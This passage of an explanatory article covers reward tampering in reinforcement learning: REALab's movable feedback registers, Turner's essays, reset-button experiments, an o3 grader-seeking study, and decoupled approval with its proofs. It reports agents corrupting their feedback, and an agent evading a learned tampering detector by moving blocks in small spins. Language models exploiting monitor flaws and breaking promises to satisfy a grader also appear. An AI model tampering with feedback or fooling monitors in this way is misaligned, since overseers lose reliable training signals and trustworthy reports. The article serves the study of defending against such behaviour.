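| 4 | Drags the base block to −20 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | Stands still | 0 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | Eats a small apple worth 1 | 1 | −20 | 1 | 21 |

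Pushing the offset block corrupts one reading, because the next write puts the block back in its correct position, but nothing puts the base block back, so dragging it corrupts every later reading. The companion paper to REALab, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), describes the same difference.

The difference matters a great deal to an agent that adds up future rewards. If it drags the base block 20 units out of place with 500 steps remaining, it will observe 10,000 more total reward than it has earned, which is far more than an apple is worth. An agent that cares only about its next reading gains 20 from moving either the base block or the offset block 20 units.

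### Decision processes with corrupt feedback

Kumar and colleagues pair the platform with a changed mathematical model, the corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state $S$, and the agent takes an action and also sends a query $K$, a question for the supervisor. The feedback function $\delta$ answers the query from the state:

$$D = \delta(S, K).$$

This is the true feedback. The action then takes the world to a new state $S'$, and the agent receives

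$$c(S', K, D),$$

where the corruption function $c$ describes whatever happens to the answer on the way. In step 2 of the table, $D$ is 0 and the agent receives 15, so the corruption is 15.

If $c$ always returns $D$ unchanged and the query asks for the reward of the action just taken, the model reduces to the standard one. Corruption depends on $S'$, the state after the agent has moved, so a push can corrupt the feedback on that same push. If the corrupted feedback is favorable, a learning algorithm that reinforces well-rated actions will reinforce the push.

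The query lets one model cover several ways of teaching an agent. A reward learner asks what reward its last step earned. An imitation learner asks what a demonstrator would do in the current state and receives an action encoded as an integer. A value-advice learner asks how good its action is and receives a rating, also called approval, that already accounts for the action's expected later consequences.

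The model also distinguishes inaccurate feedback, where $\delta$ gives the wrong answer, from insecure feedback, where $c$ can change the answer before it reaches the agent. In the kitchen, a classifier that accepts the cup in mid-air gives inaccurate feedback. The photograph and the overwritten flag make feedback insecure, because $\delta$ takes the real state of the kitchen as its input and both interfere between that state and the value the robot receives.

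In the REALab experiments, $\delta$ uses the simulator's record of the task, so the feedback is accurate and any large error must come from the registers. The experiments can isolate tampering only because somebody has written down the true feedback. One reader of the draft papers wrote on LessWrong that they were somewhat nervous about relying on a handwritten model of reliable feedback. Outside a simulator, nobody has a separate copy of $D$ to compare with the value the agent received.

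### Apples behind a door

The main task, Unlock Door, puts the agent in a large room with small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is in a second room behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first, then open the door and eat the large one. The agent has a first-person view, and its feedback register is in the large room too.

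Kumar and colleagues compared three agents:

| Agent | What it learns from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | The reward at each step, added up over the future | Carried the registers about and ignored the apples |
| Imitator | The demonstrator's action in each state | Ignored the registers |
| Value-advice learner | A rating of each action, with no weight on later feedback | Gathered apples, but tampered when it was next to a register |

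The reward learner behaved as expected from the arithmetic. The companion paper reports that the learner's observed returns were roughly 300 times those of an agent trained on secure feedback. The learner even has a reason not to finish the task. Once it has moved the base block to its advantage, the large apple would add 10 to one reading but end the episode, cutting off the inflated readings still to come.

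An imitator gains nothing from a larger number in its register, because the number names an action to copy. A corrupted value gives it the wrong action but doesn't make it more likely to corrupt the register again. This protection is limited, since the imitator still learns from the register. The companion paper found that imitation worked significantly worse when the demonstrator's actions passed through registers, and it attributes most of this to the way the registers were built.

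The value-advice learner's behaviour follows from its short horizon. Suppose the supervisor rates a step towards an apple at 0.5 and a shove at a block at −0.2. If the agent is beside the block and the shove sends it 12 units away, the agent reads roughly 12, and training reinforces the shove. From the other side of the room, no single action can move the block, so every reading equals the supervisor's rating. Walking towards the block gets a poor rating, and the agent ignores the larger reading it could get on arrival. The companion paper describes a video in which this agent gathers apples until it comes across a register, throws it, and then carries on with the task. How often the agent tampers therefore depends on where the registers are relative to the apples.

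### What passing the test would mean

Kumar and colleagues offer REALab as a unit test, which in software engineering means a small check of one specific behaviour. If an agent fails by carrying its registers around, this shows that its training method can reinforce tampering. The researchers caution that passing the test doesn't prove an agent is safe.

The companion paper counts an episode as tampering if observed and true feedback differ by more than 10 at any point. An agent that pushes the offset block to raise its reward crosses this threshold, but an agent that trips over the block on its way to an apple may cross it too. The researchers acknowledge that REALab therefore can't distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the equipment. Even an agent trained entirely on secure feedback, which could gain nothing from the registers, crossed the threshold in 6 per cent of episodes.

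Both are failures from the designer's point of view, because a corrupted reading misleads whoever relies on it, but they need different remedies. Removing the incentive to tamper would stop deliberate shoves, but it wouldn't make an agent careful to avoid accidental ones.

A unit test is also most useful when other people can run it, but REALab appears never to have been available outside DeepMind. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues call it "our internal platform", and it ran on an internal simulator built with the Unity game engine. The day after the REALab paper appeared, DeepMind (2020) described an open-source library, dm_env_rpc, that let it package and release compiled environments of this kind, but no public version of REALab seems to have followed. Nobody seems to have rebuilt it independently either, so the evidence from it still comes only from the original team's experiments.

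### Registers too far away to find

The agents never learned to tamper when the registers were too far away. The reward learner had the same objective as before, could walk over and move the base block, and would have gained just as much by doing so.

An algorithm that learns by trial and error can reinforce only what it has tried. Suppose training lasts 100,000 episodes, and an agent wandering about moves a register to its advantage in one episode out of a thousand. Training will reinforce the behaviour about a hundred times. If the register is so remote that this happens in only one episode out of a million, there is a 90 per cent chance that it never happens during training, in which case the agent will go on collecting apples as though its feedback were secure.

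Incentive and ability are therefore not enough to predict tampering. The agent also has to discover that it can tamper, either by accident or by working out how its feedback reaches it, as in Cohen's thought experiment, where an agent tests whether its reward comes from a display or from a camera. If an agent discovers things only by accident, distance from the register protects against tampering. But that protection may fail if someone moves the register closer, trains the agent for longer, or adds a bonus for exploring, even though these changes have nothing to do with the objective.

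An agent that leaves distant registers alone may therefore pass the test only because its training has not yet had any tampering to reinforce.

### Turner's objection

Exploration also matters to Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that training an agent on reward need not make it pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. An agent can fit this definition without representing reward internally. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards its actions received.

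Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that they assume far more thorough exploration than any real agent carries out. Value iteration, for example, spreads the value of each state back to all the states that lead to it, so a person who learned this way would inevitably set off to find a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Real people can avoid the drug by never trying it. The agent that never reached its registers is a small experimental example of the same thing.

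Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training room, training favours agents that head for red objects just as much as agents that head for reward. Because the registers were out of reach in Unlock Door, reward accompanied apples in every episode, and nothing in training favoured a policy aimed at the register over one aimed at apples.

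When the registers were close, reward no longer tracked apples, and the reward learner pursued reward instead of apples. By Turner's behavioural definition, that agent is a reward optimizer. Turner anticipates this case in the essay, accepts that an AI that hit its reward button while exploring early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict the effects of pressing it. Turner expects an agent that has learned to care about putting rubbish in bins to leave the button alone, because it can predict that pressing the button would train that concern away.

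REALab is therefore less of a counterexample than it first appears. Its standard reward learner builds on R2D2, which learns the values of actions and so falls outside the limits that Turner later set. The experiment does show how much depends on keeping the button away from the agent. Turner's later safeguard also requires an agent that understands its own training, and nothing in REALab suggests that the reward learner did. A more capable agent might understand its training well enough to protect its concern for rubbish bins, or to see that the button gives more reward. Whenever training includes episodes where reward and task success differ, a policy that tracks reward will outscore one that tracks the task, and training will favour it if it ever appears.

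### Replies to the objection

Turner wrote a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, after language models had become known for cheating on programming tests. In it, he distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as writing down a test's expected answers, from acting on the reward signal for its own sake. He regards almost all the observed cases as unintended solutions, and still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

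In the essay, Turner does withdraw one of the old arguments. In 2022, Turner argued that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so Turner now thinks direct reward optimization is more likely.

Readers who replied disagreed mainly about whether a model would discover reward tampering through exploration. One argued that a language model in a professionally run training system would find it very hard to stumble on a way to overwrite its reward, and so would never develop a preference for doing it. Another thought such a discovery quite plausible, and compared it to people becoming addicted to drugs. A further reply was about where in the causal chain an agent intervenes. Its author gave the example of a program that was supposed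 to run quickly but overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The author classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and so counted this as sensor tampering, whether or not the program was aiming for reward itself.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026). They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without any concept of it, and count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs about the grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) guide what it does. To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task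 they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. The training run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents implied that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent of the time when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

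This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes will score well. It does not show that the model would tamper, because the experiment offered a choice between two ways of behaving and no way to alter the grader's verdict. A model could follow a grader's preferences closely without trying to interfere with the grader.

### Agents that can reset their own needs

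Two studies from November 2026 put the means of tampering as close to the agent as possible. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in MiniGrid, a public collection of gridworlds, using PPO, a common policy-gradient method within the scope of Turner's essay. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents received an internal reward modelled on hunger. Each agent had three needs, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, for seeing new views, grasping objects and opening doors. Every need started at 0.5, grew a little at each step, and fell when the matching event occurred. The total drive was the sum of the squares, and the internal reward was the amount by which the drive fell:

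$$D_t = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the total cannot exceed $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. Researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this as safer targets, arguing that an agent gains little by going to extremes.

Metoyer then changed an action that normally does nothing so that it resets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start of an episode gives the agent the full reward of 0.75 at once. Using it again brings almost no net gain. At a growth rate of 1/160 per step, each need climbs back to 0.0625 after ten steps, so a second reset gives a reward of about 0.012, which only offsets what the agent lost as its needs grew.

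On the layouts that Metoyer sampled, reaching the goal by the shortest route adds at least 0.96 to the agent's reward, so the agent has a strong incentive to do the task whether or not it presses the button. The best policy Metoyer found presses once or twice and still reaches the goal.

Without the reset button, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve DoorKey reliably, but with it, only 2 of 80 did. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the count fell from 20 of 20 to none. Agents with the button picked up the key in 73–92 per cent of DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14–17 per cent, and most of their episodes lasted nearly the full 640 steps. Their discounted return, which gives slightly less weight to later rewards, was about 0.7, whereas a policy that pressed the button and solved the task could have earned at least 1.46.

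The details don't support the conclusion that the agents had become addicted to the button. A policy that picks among its seven actions at random presses the button on 14.3 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster. Their choices were generally still close to random. Metoyer cautiously concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, rather than that it learned to tamper.

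These agents therefore differ from REALab's reward learner, which found a form of tampering that earned very high reward and kept using it. They left more than half of the available reward uncollected, so they aren't reward optimizers in Turner's sense. The result supports the view that a trained policy need not maximise the reward used to train it, but it isn't reassuring, because the presence of the button still ruined the agents' work.

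Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full-length episode, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. The internal reward then no longer guides the agent towards keys and doors, and its frequent small pulses may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. In one group of runs, agents with no internal reward solved the task 11 times out of 20. Adding the internal reward raised this to 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

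Agents solved the task again when each button press carried a penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved DoorKey, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. But a designer can apply this penalty only if every press is visible, and a real agent may find ways to alter its reward that nobody is watching for.

Metoyer tested two tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. He did not test the effect of the setting that controls how strongly PPO favours random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failed policies are nearly random. The program that detected events also missed door openings during the first training episode in each copy of the world.

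The second study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), tests whether a reward chosen by automatic search would be more robust than one designed by hand. Metoyer searched 240 candidate rewards, each built from four needs, and selected one that helped agents learn two training tasks and a third task that the search had not used. Agents had no reset button during the search. Before collecting tampering data, Metoyer publicly registered the prediction that learning would collapse once agents had the button.

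With the button added, average success over the course of training on DoorKey fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286, although on a different set of runs. By the end of training, agents with the button were pressing it on 7.9 per cent of steps, again less often than chance. The search evaluated rewards only in worlds without a button, so it did not select for resistance to one. Metoyer recommends that the worlds used for the search include the exploits a designer can anticipate. This test covered one reward on one task, and pressing the button carried no penalty.

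## Decoupled approval: an algorithm meant to remove the incentive to tamper

In Metoyer's experiments, a penalty stopped the reset button from ruining learning, but only because the designer could see every press. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the companion paper to REALab, proposes a training method meant to give an agent no reason to tamper even when nobody notices the tampering. The agent takes one action, asks a supervisor to rate another, and learns only about the action it asked about.

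### Why the method has to assume something about corruption

No training method can cope with every kind of corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this with a pair of mirrored worlds. In the first, the true reward in state $s$ is $R(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes. In the second, the true reward is $1-R(s)$, and the corruption function flips its input before doing the same thing. The agent in the second world therefore observes

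$$C_s\big(1-(1-R(s))\big) = C_s(R(s)),$$

which is exactly what it observes in the first. It will behave identically in both, and over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$. An agent that does well in one must do badly in the other.

The theorem is about regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its world would. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. More data cannot help, because worlds with different true rewards can produce the same data. In the paper's example, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot cannot tell from its data whether the corrupt reading is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

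Part of the problem is that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so every reading of the shower's reward comes from a wet sensor. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance from a story or a careful human evaluation. If at most $q$ states corrupt the readings, and the agent can observe the shower's reward from more than $2q$ states, a majority vote gives the right answer. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. But the theorem still applies if decoupling is the only assumption, because the agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state corrupts the readings in the same way.

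Uesato and colleagues therefore assume a particular form of corruption:

$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s.$$

Here $d$ is the true feedback about a query $k$, and $s$ is the state the agent is in when it reads the feedback, after acting. The corruption $c_s$ can be any size and can differ between states, but within a state it adds the same amount to the answer to every query. The paper calls this additive query-independent corruption. A button that adds 10 to every rating fits this assumption, but persuading a supervisor to rate one kind of action more highly does not.

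### Approval and short-sighted learning

The feedback in this method is approval, the kind of rating that REALab's value-advice learner received. If the supervisor prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$ in state $s$, then $\delta(s,a_1) > \delta(s,a_2)$. The ratings only have to put the actions in the right order, not predict how much reward each action will eventually bring.

Since approval covers the future already, the agent has no need to add up later ratings. An ordinary agent maximises a sum such as

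$$d_{t+1} + \gamma d_{t+2} + \gamma^2 d_{t+3} + \dots,$$

where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on later feedback. Myopic optimisation sets $\gamma$ to 0, so that the agent chooses each action for its immediate feedback only. It can still carry out long plans. It will cross a room to open a door if the supervisor approves of each step towards the door, but the foresight then comes from the supervisor.

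The value-advice learner was myopic in this sense, but it still threw any register it happened to pass, because throwing the register inflated the rating of that same action. Decoupling is meant to remove this remaining incentive.

### Taking one action and asking about another

Uesato and colleagues introduce the idea with a version in which the agent sends the supervisor a written description of each proposed action and acts only after receiving a rating. Even if the action then wrecks the rating equipment, it can't change the rating it has already received. This version is impractical because the agent has to wait for a person at every step.

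Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It draws an action $a$ from its policy, and independently draws a query $k$ from the same policy.
2. It takes $a$, which moves the world to a new state.
3. It reads the supervisor's approval of $k$, including any corruption that $a$ has caused.
4. It adjusts the probability of $k$ according to the reading.

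The fourth step does not reward $a$ for its effect on the reading. If the agent tampers, the inflated rating goes to whichever action it happened to ask about. If the agent always set $k$ equal to $a$, the algorithm would be ordinary approval learning, with feedback coupled to the action taken.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a similar idea in 2014 with approval-directed agents, which could also ask about an action other than the one they took. When Kumar and colleagues announced decoupled approval, they described it as closely related to that proposal and to counterfactual oracles, question-answering systems that never learn from an answer a human supervisor has seen. Decoupled approval's specific contribution is to draw the query from the agent's own policy, so the supervisor evaluates actions the agent is likely to take. In the formal model of 2017, the agent instead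 gets feedback on states picked at random.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. Working earns an approval of 1. Tampering earns 0 but adds 10 to whatever approval the agent reads at that step. The agent initially chooses each half the time.

With coupled feedback, the agent reads 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so training favours tampering. Decoupled feedback has four equally likely combinations of the action taken and the action rated. The last column changes the example so that tampering inflates only the ratings of tampering, which breaks the assumption.

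| Action taken | Action asked about | Reading if tampering adds 10 to every answer | Reading if it adds 10 only to answers about tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | 1 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | 10 |

Under the original assumption, queries about working average 6 and queries about tampering average 5. Both averages are too high by 5, but the gap between them is still 1, as it is between the true approvals. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the averages are $1+10p$ and $10p$, so the gap is 1 however often it tampers.

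### Why the corruption cancels

The proof extends this to any number of actions. A policy-gradient algorithm has a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and after each reading it moves $\theta$ in the direction that makes the rated action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reading. With decoupled approval, the expected update in state $s$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big],$$

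where $s'$ is the state that the action taken leads to. The corruption $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, and the gradient depends on $k$. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the expectation splits:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero, since

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

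Only the first term is left, and it is the update the agent would have received with secure feedback. With coupled feedback, $k$ is the action taken, so the corruption and the gradient are not independent and the expectation of their product doesn't factor.

To check this on the example, suppose a single number $z$ determines the agent's probability of working, $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. At the starting value $z=0$, this probability is one half. The expected update is then 0.25 in favour of working, both with secure feedback and with corrupt but decoupled feedback. With coupled feedback, it is 2.25 in favour of tampering.

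The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering for this to hold, as long as they rate pushing a register as useless for collecting apples. Uesato and colleagues call such a supervisor tampering-agnostic and consider this the method's main advantage over penalties, which work only for tampering that somebody has thought of or can detect.

The result holds only on average, so a single reading can still mislead the agent. It might read 10 for tampering at one step and 1 for working at the next. Such errors cancel over many steps, but larger ones take longer. In the example, corruption makes the readings vary with a standard deviation of 5 around averages that are only 1 apart. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, the standard deviation would be 500, and the agent would need about 10,000 times as many readings to detect the difference as clearly.

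### A correction for Q-learning

The second version of the algorithm uses Q-learning, which stores an estimated value $Q(s,k)$ for each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest value. Each reading moves the estimate for the queried action a little towards the reading. Drawing the query and the action independently is not enough here, because the policy changes during training.

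Suppose the agent from the example goes through two phases of equal length. It tampers 90 per cent of the time in the first, where the average corruption is 9, and 10 per cent of the time in the second, where the average corruption is 1. Queries follow the same policy, so 90 per cent of the queries about tampering fall in the first phase, when readings are high, and 90 per cent of the queries about working fall in the second. Over both phases, queries about tampering average 8.2 and queries about working average 2.8, so tampering looks better even though working averages 1 higher within each phase.

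This is a case of confounding, because the policy affects both what the agent does and what it asks about, so the two become correlated over the whole of training. An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then count for more, and each action's estimate gives equal weight to the two phases. In the example, the averages return to 5 for tampering and 6 for working. Policy gradients need no separate correction, because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ already divides by the probability.

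With the correction, Uesato and colleagues prove that

$$Q(s,k) - Q(s,k') \;\to\; \delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k')$$

for every pair of actions. Individual values may be wrong, but the differences between them come out right, so the agent ends up ranking the actions as the supervisor does.

They also simulated the example, running each algorithm 100 times from random starting values. Q-learning with the correction favoured working more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. It reached that level in 15 runs without the correction and in none with coupled feedback. Policy gradient reached it in 95 runs with decoupled feedback and in none with coupled feedback. Uncorrected Q-learning often succeeded if its starting values made tampering unlikely, because the agent then seldom tampered at the same step as it asked about tampering.

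### Actions that inflate their own ratings

The last column of the table describes what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandising action, which raises the observed feedback specifically for queries about itself. Suppose an assistant persuades its user that addictive games are good for them. The user will then rate game recommendations more highly and everything else the same as before.

In the table, the average is now 1 for queries about working and 5 for queries about tampering, so training favours tampering even though the feedback is decoupled. More generally, if the agent tampers with probability $p$, the averages are 1 and $10p$. Training therefore tends to make the agent tamper more if it already tampers more than one time in ten, and less if it tampers less often than that.

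The tipping point equals the gap in true approval divided by the size of the corruption. If tampering added 1,000, a policy that tampered once in 500 steps would be past the tipping point. Decoupling still gives some protection, because with coupled feedback the agent always asks about the action it has just taken, so it reads 10 for tampering and 1 for working however rarely it tampers. Uesato and colleagues suspect they could extend their guarantee to cases where self-aggrandising actions are rare enough at every step, but they haven't proved it.

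Other violations of the assumption are less harmful. Suppose tampering replaces every rating with 10 instead of adding to it. Ratings then average $(1-p)+10p$ for queries about working and $10p$ for queries about tampering, so working stays ahead by $1-p$. The lead disappears only if the agent always tampers, and then it no longer learns anything from the supervisor. The direction of training depends mostly on whether the corruption favours queries about tampering. Corruption in REALab does not strictly satisfy the assumption, so experiments there test the method outside the conditions of its proof.

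### Results in Unlock Door

Uesato and colleagues compared the algorithms on Unlock Door, the apple-collecting task whose feedback registers the agent can move. An episode again counted as tampering if corruption exceeded 10.0 at any point. Most agents trained for eight hours (roughly 100 million steps), and the standard learner trained for 24 hours. The figures are averages over two training runs with different random seeds, measured over 5,000 episodes after training had settled.

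| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning from rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

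Replacing long-term reward with myopic approval gives the biggest improvement, cutting Q-learning's tampering rate from 78 to 26 per cent before any decoupling. Decoupling then cuts the rate by more than half for Q-learning and by two thirds for policy gradients. The decoupled policy gradient agent tampers no more than the agent with secure reward, so its remaining 6 per cent is probably accidental.

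Decoupled Q-learning still tampers twice as often as that baseline. The paper suggests this may be because the importance-sampling correction works less well when a neural network replaces the table of values.

Two seeds are few, and *Steering RL Training*, a later benchmark of measures against reward hacking in language models, found that multiple seeds are critical for judging whether an intervention works. In REALab, however, the approval agents' tampering rates differed between seeds by less than 3 percentage points, so the drop from 18 to 6 per cent is unlikely to be chance. Returns differed by up to 1, so the policy gradient's rise from 13.4 to 13.7 does not show a real gain in performance. The standard learner's tampering rate was much less stable, varying by 20 points across three seeds.

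The imitation learners' results indirectly support the theory. Random movements often knocked a register out of place for a whole episode, which shifted every reading by the same amount. An approval learner can tolerate this shift because the differences between ratings stay the same, but an imitator copies the wrong action. One imitation method lost about half its return when its feedback passed through registers, and another lost about three quarters.

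Decoupling made a larger difference in artificial worlds designed to fit the theory more closely. Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 of these worlds, each with ten states, four actions and corruptions larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy gradient earned more than 80 per cent of the supervisor's return in all 1,000 worlds, but the coupled one did so in 35 per cent of them.

A second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, is less informative about decoupling because its supervisor had learned to give tampering low ratings, which could discourage tampering even without decoupling. The standard learner tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, while every approval agent, coupled or decoupled, did so in 1 to 3 per cent. The researchers had changed supervisors because an earlier one, which was indifferent to tampering, often disturbed the registers when it did the task itself, and agents trained on its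 ratings did the same. Decoupling protects an agent from corrupted ratings, but it doesn't correct the supervisor's own preferences.

### Penalising tampering with a learned detector

A more obvious approach is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability that an agent was tampering, using labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour from standard learners and agents with secure rewards. They then penalised a standard learner in proportion to that estimate. Because an agent that kept tampering could override the penalty, they also ended the episode whenever the estimate exceeded 0.5.

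The detector did well in preliminary tests. On a standard learner that had not contributed to the detector's training examples, it caught every episode with tampering and fired in 98 per cent of all episodes. It never ended an episode early for the agent with secure rewards. When that agent trained with the penalty, its accidental tampering fell from 6 to 2 per cent, and its return barely changed, from 14.8 to 14.4.

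But the standard learner trained against the detector tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, slightly more often than the learner that faced no detector, which tampered in 78 per cent. The learner trained against the detector had a mean return of 1.2, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

The penalised agent had found a different way to move the blocks. The standard learner carried one block into place, while the penalised agent spun between the two and moved each a little at a time. The detector had been trained on agents that gained nothing by evading it, and its perfect score on the held-out learner showed only that it could recognise tampering by more agents of that kind. The penalised agent was trained against the detector, which favoured whatever tampering the detector missed.

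The agent tampered with the register and fooled a detector that was working as designed, which are two of the things that the kitchen example separates. A better detector might have recognised the spinning, but the agent could still have earned the large reward for moving the blocks by any method that the new detector missed.

The agent also took longer to find this behaviour than the standard learner took to find its own. A designer who looked only at early training could have concluded that the penalty had worked. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, or combining a penalty with decoupled approval. The penalty would discourage detected tampering, and decoupling would avoid rewarding the rest.

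Language models have shown similar behaviour. In the coding environment of *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on monitors reduced reward hacking more than screening did, but in some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitors.

### What the supervisor has to know

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true rewards. Its approval of an action was the value it gave to that action minus its average value for all actions:

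$$\delta(s,k) = Q(s,k) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k'} Q(s,k').$$

This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of corrupted feedback, but it assumes that accurate approval is available. Anyone who could build such a supervisor for a real task would already have an agent that could do it.

A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never takes. If the kitchen robot moves left and asks about moving right, the supervisor can't wait to see where moving right would have led. Coupled feedback is easier to give because the supervisor can watch what happens. Judging untaken actions is especially hard for small motor commands, and Uesato and colleagues expect real applications to use larger actions, such as choosing a place to go.

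Larger actions create a different problem, because a single instruction to another program might set off a long sequence of events that includes tampering. Even a myopic agent could therefore tamper in one step. Decoupling would stop the resulting corruption from reinforcing the instruction, but it wouldn't help if the supervisor approved of the instruction without noticing what it would cause. In that case, even the uncorrupted feedback would be wrong.

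The amount of feedback is also a concern. A person giving one rating per second without stopping would need more than three years to rate 100 million steps. Other approval-based methods have needed far less, and one learned the Atari game *Bowling* from under 15 minutes of human feedback. However, nobody tried to reduce the number of ratings in these experiments.

A subtler problem is that the network rated each action as if the agent would act optimally afterwards. A narrow path along a cliff may be the best route for an expert but a bad one for a learner that often stumbles. Ideally, the ratings would depend on how well the agent currently behaves and change as it improves, but according to the paper, this may be unnatural for human supervisors.

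The strongest guarantees apply to tabular agents, which store a separate value for each action in each state. In a neural network, an update for one query also changes what the agent does in other situations. The expected policy-gradient update is still correct for a network, but that doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy, or that the trained agent won't tamper if it meets an opportunity that training never included.

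### Later uses of the idea

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats decoupled approval as a special case of a more general method. A designer marks part of the world as delicate, meaning the agent should have no incentive to control it. The agent then scores each action as if that part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. In one example, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get past, while an agent trained with the new objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. In decoupled approval, the delicate part is the mechanism that produces the feedback, and the default is a second action drawn independently from the agent's own policy.

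The paper adds that an agent with no incentive to control something may still affect it as a side effect. Removing the incentive did not guarantee safety in a simulated recommendation system, where good recommendations tended to change users' preferences anyway.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) treats decoupling as a form of process-based feedback, which rates the steps an agent takes instead of the final result. It calls the decoupling algorithms "a particularly pure version" because they prevent feedback from depending directly on outcomes. It argues against relying on penalties for tampering because they cover only the tampering people can detect, and it is hard to see how anyone would determine whether a system had influenced its users' preferences. Its experiments provide no evidence on tampering, since they train models to solve school mathematics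 problems.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical learning method based on current utility optimisation. This approach is close to the current-reward-function optimisation that Everitt and colleagues traced to Schmidhuber and, unlike decoupled approval, doesn't depend on separating queries from actions.

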